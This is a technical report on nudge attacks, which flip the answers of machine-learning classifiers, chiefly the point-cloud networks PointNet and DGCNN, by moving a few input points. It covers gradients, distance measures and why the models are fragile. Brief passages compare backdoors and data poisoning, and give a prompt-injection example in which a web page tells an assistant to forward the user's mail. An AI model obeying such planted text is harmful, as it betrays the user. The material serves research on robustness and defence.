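# Nudge attacks on machine-learning systems

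## What a nudge attack is

A nudge attack changes a trained machine-learning model's answer by altering only a few elements of its input, chosen because the model's output depends on them. Four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge named the attack in *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2020). They gave the shape of a computer monitor to a deep neural network (DNN) that sorts three-dimensional shapes into ten kinds of object, and it classified the monitor correctly. When they moved some of the points that made up the shape, the network classified it as a chair or a table. They did this by moving 150 points, ten points and a single point.

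### Classifiers, scores and gradients

The network in that experiment is a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of labels, or classes. It computes a score for each class, usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. In an invented example, the network gives the monitor shape a probability of 0.55 for "monitor" and 0.30 for "table", with the rest spread over the other eight classes, so the margin is 0.25. If a change to the input moves 0.13 from "monitor" to "table", the probabilities become 0.42 and 0.43, and the network returns "table".

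The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible inputs, where the top two scores tie. The attacker tries to move an input across it.

To find a way across, attackers use a tool from training, the gradient of a loss. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. It is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. In the invented case, this loss rises from 0.60 to 0.87. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the algorithm shifts the parameters to reduce the loss.

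An attacker who knows a model's parameters can use nearly the same computation as training, but to cause errors instead of reducing them. They hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input, which gives a rate of change for each number in the input. The sign of each rate shows which way to push that number, and its size shows how much a small push would matter. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023), an overview for mathematicians, calls the underlying weakness instability, meaning extreme sensitivity of the output to changes in the input.

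### Point clouds

A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with three coordinates, that represents the surface of an object or a scene. The points are unordered, and no lines or faces join them. Many point clouds come from LiDAR (Light Detection and Ranging), a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce the points. Some self-driving cars use LiDAR to locate the vehicles and people around them, the application Zhao and colleagues had in mind.

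Their monitor came from ModelNet10, a public collection of object shapes with 3,991 training examples and 908 test examples, not from a car's sensor. They reduced each shape to 1,024 points with three coordinates each, so the classifier's input is 3,072 numbers. They count a moved point as one altered element, even though moving it may change all three coordinates. The shapes are also cleaner than sensor recordings from a road, which normally contain stray points.

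Most attacks on point-cloud classifiers before 2020 altered a large number of points. One common approach, which follows the gradient on all points at once, changed 1,003 points in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Changing that many is difficult on a real LiDAR because, as they observe, an attacker needs a laser or mirror system for each false point and has to coordinate them in space and time. They were therefore interested in attacks with a small point budget, which is the number of points the attacker may alter.

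### Adversarial examples

Nudge attacks belong to a larger and older family of attacks. By 2004, spammers were adding innocuous "good words" to their messages to get past filters, and the term "adversarial example" followed in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image *x* and chose a wrong label for it. They then looked for the smallest perturbation *r* (the difference between the altered input and the original) that would make the network assign that label to *x* + *r*, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an optimisation routine that approximates it.

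The routine produced an adversarial example for every image the researchers tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. In one display, AlexNet, an influential image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The researchers were more surprised that a fair share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

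A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single gradient computation is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method adds this perturbation to the input:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the input, y the correct label and ε a small constant; ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each pixel moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With ε at 0.007, which matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered images wrong with ε at 0.25, a much larger change that still left the digits legible.

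A perturbation of this kind is dense, meaning that it changes nearly every element slightly. A nudge attack changes only a few elements but can move each of them a good deal further. In the ten-point version of the monitor experiment, the attacker can move ten of the 1,024 points, and the other 1,014 stay unchanged.

That freedom does not fit well with the original idea of an adversarial example, since Szegedy and colleagues wanted changes that nobody would notice. Later definitions tend to drop this requirement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and does not require the change to be hard to see. This looser definition suits nudge attacks better. *Adversarial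 Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) notes that a single altered point can fool the classifier in some cases when it is far from the object's surface. A person looking at the cloud might well notice such a point.

### The definition and the name

Zhao and colleagues define nudge attacks as attacks that perturb only a few points of an input point cloud, but they set no upper limit. Most of their experiments use budgets of 1, 10 and 150 points, and one comparison goes up to 200. Since 150 points make up about 15 per cent of a 1,024-point shape, "few" is a loose description of the larger budgets. Their method only moves existing points. If it added or deleted points, a defender could reject any cloud with the wrong total.

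The name "nudge attack" has two explanations. First, an attacker might carry out the attack by physically nudging an object near the target, or get the same result with small reflective objects or a laser aimed at the LiDAR. Second, the attack resembles jogging a marksman's elbow. A jog at the right moment can make him miss, but making him hit a different, chosen target takes more strength or skill.

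An attack is untargeted if any changed answer counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In a targeted example, Higham used an attack algorithm to alter a photograph of a golden retriever so that a network would label it "cabbage butterfly", one of the network's 1,000 categories. The network returned that label, though the altered picture still looks like the same dog. In an untargeted attack, any of the other 998 wrong labels would also have counted as success.

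Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones for a geometric reason. An untargeted attack succeeds if the input crosses the decision boundary anywhere, so the attacker can choose the easiest crossing. A targeted attack has to move the input into the region of one particular class, which may be far away. Zhao and colleagues found results that fit this explanation. On the network from the monitor experiment, moving ten points changed the answer for about 92 per cent of the shapes they tested but produced a wrong answer chosen in advance for only about 67 per cent.

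The comparison with the marksman explains why some answers are harder to bring about than others. It doesn't apply to the number of points in the definition, which the physical meaning of "nudge" explains better.

### Three conditions

The definition has three conditions, none of them specific to point clouds. The attacker alters the input while the model is in use, after training has fixed its parameters. The attacker alters only a few elements, such as points, pixels or words. The attacker also chooses those elements for their effect on the model, either by using the gradient or by trying many candidates and keeping the best. Vassilev and colleagues would classify such an attack as evasion, their term for changes to a deployed model's input that alter its predictions. The fast gradient sign method is also evasion, but it fails the second condition because it changes nearly every element.

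Random noise does not meet the third condition. Zhao and colleagues tested this on PointNet, another point-cloud network, with shapes from a larger collection of 40 object classes. Displacing ten randomly chosen points changed the network's answer for 18 per cent of the shapes. Displacing ten points chosen by the attack changed it for 62 per cent, even though the random displacements were larger overall. With a single point, the gap was narrower, at 12 per cent for random displacement and 25 per cent for the attack, so random displacement could also produce a fair part of the one-point result on this network.

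The contrast is starker for image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues measured perturbations by the typical change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 made one small network that reads handwritten digits misread every digit in its training set. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, made it misread 5 per cent.

Data poisoning does not meet the first condition, because the attacker interferes with training. Spam filters were an early target, in 2008. An attacker who can plant messages in a filter's training data can make the filter misclassify messages that nobody has altered.

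Backdoors are easier to confuse with nudge attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the model associates a pattern with a label, and later adds the pattern to an input. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image model return whatever label the attacker has chosen. Both attacks look the same when the model is used, because changing a few elements of the input has a large effect. But the backdoor attacker trained the model to respond to the white square, and a model trained without tampering would probably ignore it. In a nudge attack, the attacker takes the model as it is and searches for elements on which its output already depends. A developer can therefore keep this kind of backdoor out by tightly controlling the training data, but this does not stop a nudge attack.

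Prompt injection is an attack on systems built around language models. It exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. For example, an assistant that summarises web pages might read a page containing a sentence that tells it to forward the user's mail to a stranger. If the assistant complies, it does so because of what the sentence means. The attacker may write one line or three paragraphs, and does not need to find out which words already on the page affect the output, so neither the second condition nor the third has to hold. Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from a nudge attack than the other cases are, because an attacker could also search for a few characters that change a language model's output whatever they mean to a reader. That attack would satisfy all three conditions.

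### How far the label has spread

The term "nudge attack" is not widely used. Naderi and Bajić describe nudge attacks in their survey of attacks on point-cloud classifiers, among attacks that shift points without adding or removing any, but leave them out of their table of popular attacks. The survey also covers similar attacks under other names. In a "minimal attack", a term in the attacker's objective keeps the number of altered points low. In a "one point attack", the attacker shifts a single point, and can find candidates by ranking the points by their importance to the classification.

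Outside work on point clouds, the usual terms are "sparse attack" and "sparse adversarial perturbation". A perturbation is sparse if it leaves most elements of the input unchanged, so that a list of the changes is mostly zeros. Results on sparse attacks are relevant to nudge attacks wherever the three conditions hold.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized a second technical meaning of "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In this sense, a nudge changes how options are presented to people, for example by preselecting a default, without removing any option or changing the incentives. This report uses "choice-architecture nudge" for this sense, which matters for language models and AI agents because they can also be given choices with a preselected default.

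## What counts as a small change

The definition of a nudge attack limits how many elements the attacker alters, but not by how much. Whether the change is small therefore depends on how one measures it. Researchers who attack image classifiers mostly use the L0, L2 and L∞ measures. Those who attack point-cloud models often also use the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances.

### Number, length and largest change

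L0, L2 and L∞ are all computed from the perturbation, written as a list of numbers r₁, r₂, …, rₙ with one entry for each number in the input. An entry is zero if the attacker left that number unchanged.

- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero.
- L2 is the straight-line length of the perturbation, √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).
- L∞ is the size of the largest entry, ignoring its sign.

The fast gradient sign method limits a perturbation's L∞ to ε, while a nudge attack limits its L0. Doubling every entry of a perturbation doubles its L2 and L∞ but doesn't change its L0, so a limit on L0 alone doesn't limit how far the perturbation moves the input. For point clouds, Naderi and Bajić count L0 in points rather than coordinates, which makes it the same as the point budget.

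The measures can diverge widely for a cloud of 1,024 points, which has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose that one attacker moves a single point by 1.0 along one axis, and another adds 0.018 to every coordinate, which shifts the whole cloud slightly in one direction. Both perturbations have an L2 length of about 1.0, since 0.018 × √3,072 is about 1.0. But the second changes 3,072 times as many coordinates, and its largest single change is about 55 times smaller. A rule that capped L∞ at 0.02 would therefore allow only the uniform shift, and a rule that let only one point change would do the reverse.

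### Distances between unordered points

L0, L2 and L∞ compare two inputs entry by entry. This suits images, where each pixel in one picture corresponds to the pixel in the same position in the other. But the points in a point cloud have no fixed order. If a program lists the same 1,024 points backwards, the shape is identical, but the L2 distance would be large. The comparison also fails when an attacker adds or deletes points, because the two lists then differ in length.

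The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances avoid both problems by matching each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, define them for an original cloud P and an altered cloud P′ as follows:

Hausdorff(P, P′) = max { max over p in P of d(p, P′), max over p′ in P′ of d(p′, P) }

Chamfer(P, P′) = max { mean over p in P of d(p, P′), mean over p′ in P′ of d(p′, P) }

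Here d(p, P′) is the straight-line distance from the point p to the nearest point of P′. The Hausdorff distance is the worst mismatch anywhere in the two clouds, and the Chamfer distance is a typical mismatch. Both formulas measure in two directions because one direction can miss a point that has moved far away. The gap it leaves in the surface has close neighbours, so measuring only from the original cloud to the altered one would give a tiny distance. Measuring from the altered cloud back to the original detects the stray point.

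Papers compute the Chamfer distance differently. Kim and colleagues take the larger of the two averages, other researchers add them, and Naderi and Bajić square the distances first. Values from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

In the worked example, the uniform shift moves each point by 0.018 × √3, or 0.031, and the Hausdorff distance equals that displacement. The table gives the other values, on the assumption that the single moved point was already the outermost on its side and moved further out, and that the points are not close together.

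| Measure | One coordinate moved by 1.0 | Every coordinate moved by 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, in coordinates | 1 | 3,072 |
| L0, in points | 1 | 1,024 |
| L2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L∞ | 1.0 | 0.018 |
| Hausdorff distance | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.001 | 0.031 |

The single moved point is the larger change by a factor of about 32 under Hausdorff distance, but the smaller one by the same factor under Chamfer distance, which averages the one long move over 1,024 points. An attack that moves one point a long way can look small if a paper reports only the Chamfer distance.

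Real attacks can also be small by one measure and large by another. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) attacked PointNet by moving one point per shape. The average Hausdorff distance was about 0.85, while the Chamfer distance was below 0.001. On a later network, PointNet++, the average Hausdorff distance was about 16. Each axis of the objects had been scaled to run from −1 to 1, so the moved point was typically about eight times the full width of that range from the object. Tan and Kotthaus concede that a defence that removes outlying points would easily filter out such changes.

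Neither distance depends directly on how many points the attacker altered. Kim and colleagues observe that adding exact copies of existing points leaves both distances at zero. In their own attack, they tried to keep both the number of altered points and the distance low by minimising a weighted sum of the two. It moved 36 points on average, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.019. An earlier attack that they ran for comparison moved 967 points, about 27 times as many, with a similar Hausdorff distance of 0.024.

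Zhao and colleagues fixed the number of points but did not limit the total distance they could move. Their one-point attack on PointNet had an average L2 of 1.68, which for a single point is the distance it moved. With 200 points, the average was 8.74, slightly more than the 8.18 for the attack that changed 1,003 points. A nudge therefore changes few points but can move them far. The survey by Naderi and Bajić suggests that an attack limited to one point may have to move it far.

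### Three meanings of "small"

A change can be small because people hardly perceive it, because it involves few elements, or because it takes the attacker little effort or money. L0 counts the changed elements, and researchers often use L2 and L∞ as rough stand-ins for what people perceive, but none of the three measures the attacker's effort or spending. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image moved sideways by one pixel. Few people would notice, but for most images the change is large by all three measures because nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's value.

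In practice, a change can fit one of the three meanings without fitting all of them. If an attacker moves one point in a point cloud of a monitor far away from the rest, anyone who looks at the cloud will see it. The change is still a nudge attack if the attacker chose it for its effect on the model. Its visibility may not matter, since a self-driving car can classify a cloud without showing it to anybody.

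The uniform shift of 0.018 is the opposite case. It leaves the shape intact, and a person would hardly notice it. It may take almost no effort, because pushing the object slightly to one side moves all its points at once. But it changes every element, so it isn't a nudge attack. It may not even work, because a program that centres each cloud before classifying it would remove the shift.

A reflective object placed beside the target is harder to judge. Placing it is a single action, probably easier than aiming a laser. The number of altered points depends on the object's size and on how many of the sensor's pulses hit it. Where it blocks the view of the target, pulses bounce back from the object instead of the surface behind it, which in effect moves points. Where it sticks out at the side, it adds points, so L0 and L2 no longer apply without a rule for matching old points to new ones, though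 the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances still apply. A passer-by could see the object without finding it suspicious. One cannot tell from the object alone whether this is a nudge attack, because that depends on how few points change and whether the attacker chose the position for its effect.

In text, an attacker might replace one word of a twenty-word sentence with a synonym. If each word counts as an element, L0 is 1, and the change is a nudge if the attacker picked the word for its effect. L2 and L∞ have no obvious meaning here, because one cannot subtract "film" from "movie". A common substitute is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Turning "film" into "movie" takes five edits and hardly affects the meaning, while one edit turns "the clinic is now open" into "the clinic is not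 open". Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about using such measures to compare the outputs of language models in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

The clinic example also shows why researchers limit distance. A model that answers questions about opening hours should change its answer when "now" becomes "not", so a different answer is not an error. To count errors, researchers need alterations that don't change the correct answer. Keeping the distance small is one way to get such alterations without having a person check each one.

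### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Much research on image classifiers still includes imperceptibility in the definition of an adversarial perturbation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for example, defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes that flip a model's prediction, and describes limits on their L∞, L2 or L0 norm as the common way to constrain them.

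Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Brain, had objected to this practice eight years earlier. They found that more than fifty papers on defences used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may alter it by up to a fixed distance. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Attackers may well benefit from being discreet, but if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one or start from a different input.

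Gilmer and colleagues give examples in which attackers have different amounts of freedom to change the input. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter, because viewers don't mind. A malware author can rewrite the program however they like, as long as it still works. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues also discuss a favourite example in the literature, in which an attacker alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over would be easier than altering it and requires no knowledge of machine learning. In one well-known demonstration, the stickers on the sign were obvious, and the change was small only by the L0 measure, which counts how many pixels differ.

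Gilmer and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment on handwritten digits. The best defence at the time aimed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit. They ignored the limit and changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that each digit stayed recognisable. The defended model got none of the altered images right. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and the median number of attempts before the model made a mistake was six. This is good evidence that a defence that works within a distance limit may fail against other changes, although it comes from one defence tested on one simple set of images.

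The objection has less force against a limit on the number of altered elements (an L0 limit) than against a limit on visibility. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam filters that used an L0 limit, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit. They reject L0 limits for malware, where the author has no reason to keep the number of altered features low. An L0 limit therefore makes sense if each additional alteration makes the attack harder. This is true of a laser attack on a LiDAR, as Zhao and colleagues argue. The argument is weaker for the reflective object, which can alter several points as easily as one.

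The criticism partly applies to nudge attacks too. Zhao and colleagues also took their starting shapes from a standard test collection, whereas a real attacker could wait for a shape that the model is already likely to misclassify. In the extreme version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify an ordinary input, which happens at the model's normal error rate.

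### Distance as a test of models

The best defence of distance limits is that they make a good test, whether or not attackers obey them. Schwinn and colleagues write the test as a search for the worst case:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

Here f is the model, x the original input, C(x) the set of altered inputs that the rules permit, and d a measure of how much the output differs. If C(x) contained every possible input, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The model would correctly answer "dog", and the test would reveal nothing. A limit on distance from x excludes such cases and gives every research group the same task, so they can compare their results.

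Limiting how many points an attacker can move can also keep the correct label unchanged, even with no limit on distance. If the attacker moves ten points in a point cloud of a monitor, the rest still trace its outline, so "monitor" remains the right answer wherever the ten end up. If the attacker moves 150 points, it is less certain that "monitor" is still right.

Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to devise the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the 2018 critique but recorded some disagreement in it. He argued that studying small perturbations can be useful basic research, which may later help with security. He and his colleagues had meant the distance limit as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. According to the critique, this had not happened by 2018. The most successful defences relied on training directly against the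 chosen measure and did not seem to protect against other kinds of change.

Researchers still make a more modest claim, that resistance to small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against language models, makes this claim and cites Gilmer and colleagues for it. The reasoning is that an attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a model that fails against small changes is not safe from less restricted attackers either. This holds only if the attacker can make the small change, which is easy with an image file. With a LiDAR, however, moving all 1,024 points by 0.031, each in a chosen direction, is probably much harder than moving one point a long way. For such a sensor, passing a test with a point budget is closer to a necessary condition for robustness than passing one with a small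 L∞ limit.

Rando and colleagues observe that researchers who work on language models now almost always drop the limits and let the attacker write anything, because a model should not produce harmful text whatever the input. This is closer to the freedom that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study, but it has made attacks and defences harder to compare. Rando and colleagues also judge that the old toy problem remains largely unsolved. Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. They call the older distance limits "tractable but incomplete", and recommend that researchers return to narrower problems on which they can measure progress.

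## Why a small change can move a model's output

A model's answer changes when a perturbation reduces its margin to zero. For a small perturbation, the loss of margin is roughly a sum with one term for each altered number. Each term is the size of the change multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. The sum can be large because thousands of small terms add up or because a few terms are large. Nudge attacks work on models where a few large terms make the sum large.

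### The largest change within a budget

Let m(x) be the margin at an input x. The arithmetic is simplest with the scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, so m(x) here is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. The answer flips when m drops below zero. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the input's n numbers. For a small perturbation r,

m(x + r) ≈ m(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

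The attacker wants the terms after m(x) to have the most negative sum the budget allows. Reversing every sign in r reverses the sign of the sum, so the largest possible fall equals the largest possible rise.

Suppose first that no entry of r may exceed c in absolute value, which is an L∞ limit. Each term can then contribute at most c|gᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum in every term by moving each number by exactly c, as in the fast gradient sign method, so the largest change is c(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

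Now suppose the attacker may alter only k numbers, each by at most c. Altering number i contributes at most c|gᵢ|, so the attacker does best by choosing the k numbers with the largest |gᵢ|. The largest change is c times the sum of those k values. For a point budget, where each of k points may move a distance c in any direction, the same reasoning applies with the length of each point's three-number gradient in place of |gᵢ|.

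An L2 limit of c gives c times the L2 length of g, and the best perturbation points along the gradient. In general, for any norm (a measure of size that doubles when the perturbation doubles), the largest change is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient:

‖g‖* = max { g₁r₁ + … + gₙrₙ : ‖r‖ ≤ 1 }

L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is the sum of absolute values. The rule doesn't apply directly to a limit of k changed numbers, because L0 is not a norm. Averaging two permitted perturbations can produce one that alters 2k numbers. But permitting such averages never raises the maximum of a linear sum, and the enlarged set does correspond to a norm. In that set, no entry exceeds c in absolute value, and the absolute values add up to at most kc. The rule therefore covers nudge attacks too, provided that each move has a maximum size. Without one, under the linear approximation, an attacker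 could change the score without limit by moving a single sensitive number far enough.

### Two linear models

The approximation is exact for a linear model, because the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the gradient is the list of weights. For example, two linear models might each have 3,072 input coordinates, three for each point in a cloud of 1,024, and a margin of 0.5. The first model's weights are all 0.01. The second has one weight of 0.6, and the rest are zero. The table shows how much different perturbations change each model's score.

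| Perturbation | Every weight 0.01 | One weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates by 0.018, worst signs | 0.553, flips the answer | 0.011 |
| All coordinates by 0.018, random signs | about 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Most sensitive coordinate by 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.6, flips the answer |

The first model resists the single move but fails against the dense shift, and the second does the reverse. With moves of 1.0, an attacker would have to alter 51 coordinates to defeat the first model, because altering 50 produces only a tie.

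The two models' gradients have almost the same L2 length, 0.554 and 0.6, so a test with an L2 budget of 1.0 would flip both models' outputs and make them look similarly fragile. The test would not show how concentrated each model's sensitivity is in a few inputs, which is the difference that matters for a nudge attack.

Random signs do little to the first model because the terms cancel. Each term is plus or minus 0.00018, and the sum of 3,072 such terms has a standard deviation of 0.00018 × √3,072, or about 0.01. The worst choice of signs produces a sum about 55 times as large. Random noise would have to produce a sum 50 standard deviations from its average to flip the answer, which helps explain why adversarial perturbations do so much more damage than noise of the same size. In the second model, the signs hardly matter, and the attacker's advantage comes from knowing which coordinate to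 move.

Point-cloud classifiers seem closer to the second model. Tan and Kotthaus cite earlier work that estimated how much each point contributes to such a network's output and found the contributions extremely sparse.

### Where the approximation fails

Higham says the gradient gives the most damaging direction "locally", but a nudge attack can go well beyond that region. If the gradient changes by at most H for each unit of distance, the error of the linear estimate is at most H/2 times the squared L2 length of the perturbation. Doubling the distance can therefore quadruple the error, so the estimate is least reliable for one-point attacks, which tend to move their single point a long way.

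Many networks have no such smooth bound. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps at zero. A network made of these units is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient in one region gives no information about the next. An input can also have a gradient of zero and still strongly affect the output once it moves far enough.

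Gradients can also understate an input's influence. When a network is very confident, some of its internal values level off, and the gradient is almost zero even for inputs that led to the answer. This problem, called saturation, is one reason Tan and Kotthaus choose their points with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Many attack algorithms also take short steps and recompute the gradient after each, which follows the curve of the model's output better than a single long step.

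### PointNet and its critical points

In PointNet, one moved point can do far more damage than one missing point. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, needed a network whose output does not depend on the order in which a program lists the points. They pass each point through the same small network h, which turns its three coordinates into K numbers called features. For each feature, max pooling then keeps only the largest value over all points. The final layers, γ, compute the class scores from these K maxima:

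f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ(max { h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) })

A point influences the result only if it supplies at least one of the maxima. Qi and colleagues use the term "critical point set" for a set of points that supplies all the maxima, and they prove that it needs no more than K points. Deleting the other points, or adding new ones whose features stay below the maxima, does not change the output.

Suppose a network computes two features for each point in a cloud, and the cloud's four points have features (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3). Max pooling keeps (0.9, 0.8), so the first two points are critical. If an attacker deletes the first point, the result falls to (0.5, 0.8), because the third point now has the largest first feature. If the attacker instead moves the fourth point, whose gradient was zero before the move, so that its features become (1.5, 1.2), it supplies both maxima and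 the other three points no longer affect the result.

Deleting points is therefore a weak attack on such a network. On a real surface, a critical point usually has neighbours with similar features, so deleting it lowers the maxima only slightly. Moving a point into empty space can raise many maxima at once, and the increase is limited only by the features that h produces there.

The experiments fit this asymmetry. When Qi and colleagues removed half the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points. Even deliberate deletion is fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues found that an attack that deletes 200 chosen points left PointNet with 68 per cent accuracy, while their own attack, which moved 100 points, left it with 2 per cent. The deletion attack came from *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), so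 the two methods differ in more than whether they delete or move points.

The theorem limits the number of critical points to K, but PointNet normally has K = 1,024 features and the standard test clouds have 1,024 points, so every point could be critical. The evidence that there are few critical points comes from pictures of trained networks, in which these points trace a rough skeleton of the object.

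Kim and colleagues tested whether attacks find these points. Their search started from a random selection, yet about half of its final points were critical, and about 80 per cent were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. That suggests a link, though its strength depends on what share of all points is critical. On scans of real objects, starting the search from the critical points instead reduced the average number of points needed from 37 to 29, but the search succeeded slightly less often.

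An attacker can also exploit the alignment step in the full version of PointNet, which first runs a miniature PointNet over the whole cloud to compute a 3 × 3 matrix, then multiplies every point by that matrix to bring the object into a standard position. Moving one point can change the matrix and so shift the other 1,023. The critical-point theorem describes only the simpler network without this step.

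### DGCNN and its neighbourhoods

PointNet computes each point's features without looking at the points around it. Wang, Sun and colleagues saw this as a limitation and built DGCNN, the network from the monitor experiment, to capture local shape (*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, 2018). For each point, DGCNN finds the 20 nearest points and computes features from the point's position and the differences between it and each neighbour. It then keeps the largest value of each feature within the neighbourhood. Four layers do this in turn, and each finds new neighbours using the previous layer's features, so two corners of a table that are far apart in space can become neighbours. At the end, DGCNN pools over the whole cloud, as PointNet does.

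In DGCNN, a moved point can affect the features of other points before the final pooling. Each of the 1,024 points has a list of 20 neighbours, so each point appears in 20 lists on average. A move may therefore affect about 20 points after one layer, up to about 400 after two, and potentially the whole cloud after three. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *DUP-Net* that the critical-point theorem holds only for networks with PointNet's structure. In DGCNN, deleting a point that supplies none of the final maxima can still change the points that do.

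Zhao and colleagues found DGCNN more fragile than PointNet in most of their tests. With ten points, their untargeted attack on the ten-class collection succeeded more than twice as often on DGCNN as on PointNet. They suggest that DGCNN's "global" choice of nearest neighbours exposes it to perturbations from everywhere, whereas PointNet "samples local points", which reduces the noise that reaches each one.

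This description doesn't match how the two networks work. PointNet has no neighbourhoods to sample. Wang and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own design, DGCNN, in which each point's only neighbour is itself, and write that PointNet considers "global but not local geometry". DGCNN adds local information.

In PointNet, a perturbation stays within the moved point's features until the final pooling, while in DGCNN it spreads earlier. This difference does not fully explain how the two models respond to a moved point. PointNet's pooling covers the whole cloud, so one point can still replace many maxima. In DGCNN, the spreading should be weakest for long moves, because a point that ends up far from the object is no longer among the 20 nearest neighbours of any other point in the first layer. In that layer, it directly affects only itself and the points that have lost it as a neighbour.

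If the explanation is right, DGCNN should also be more fragile than PointNet under other attacks, but other groups found the reverse. Kim and colleagues fooled PointNet on 89 per cent of shapes by moving an average of 36 points, but fooled DGCNN on only 62 per cent, moving an average of 107. Tan and Kotthaus, who let a single point move a long way, also had slightly more success against PointNet. Even in the results of Zhao and colleagues, some attacks succeeded more often on PointNet, including the targeted one-point attacks on the 40-class collection and on indoor room scans.

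Zhao and colleagues tuned their attack on PointNet and reused the settings on DGCNN. This should have made PointNet look worse, so the fragility they measured in DGCNN is probably real for their networks and their attack. But the conflicting results suggest that this fragility depends on the attack or the training, not on neighbourhoods alone. A direct test would attack versions of DGCNN that differ only in the number of neighbours. Such networks are easy to train, and Wang and colleagues report accuracies between 90.5 and 92.9 per cent for versions with 5, 10, 20 and 40 neighbours.

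### Four explanations of adversarial examples

The first-order rule describes the effect of a gradient but does not explain why training produces gradients that an attacker can exploit. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations. Only the geometric one predicts how many elements an attacker must alter, and its estimate is in the tens. The other three are consistent with a model that can be fooled by changing a single element, but they predict this only with a further assumption about how the sensitivity is distributed.

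#### Near-linearity

In the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks consist largely of linear or nearly linear parts, so they respond to small changes almost as a linear model would. They also pointed out that inputs have very many elements, so tiny changes to each can add up. If each of n elements changes by ε, and the weights have an average absolute size of w, the worst-case effect on a linear model's output is εwn, which grows with n even though each change stays tiny.

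The main evidence for the linear explanation is that a method that would find the worst perturbation exactly in a linear network also fools real networks in a single step. The explanation can also account for transfer, where a perturbation made for one model fools another, if models trained on the same task end up with similar weights.

But a linear model with many inputs does not necessarily produce a large sum. The second linear model has just as many inputs, and the dense shift barely affects it. Networks trained on adversarial examples also resist small changes much better, although they consist of the same nearly linear parts. Linearity therefore explains how small effects add up, but something else must determine the size of the weights.

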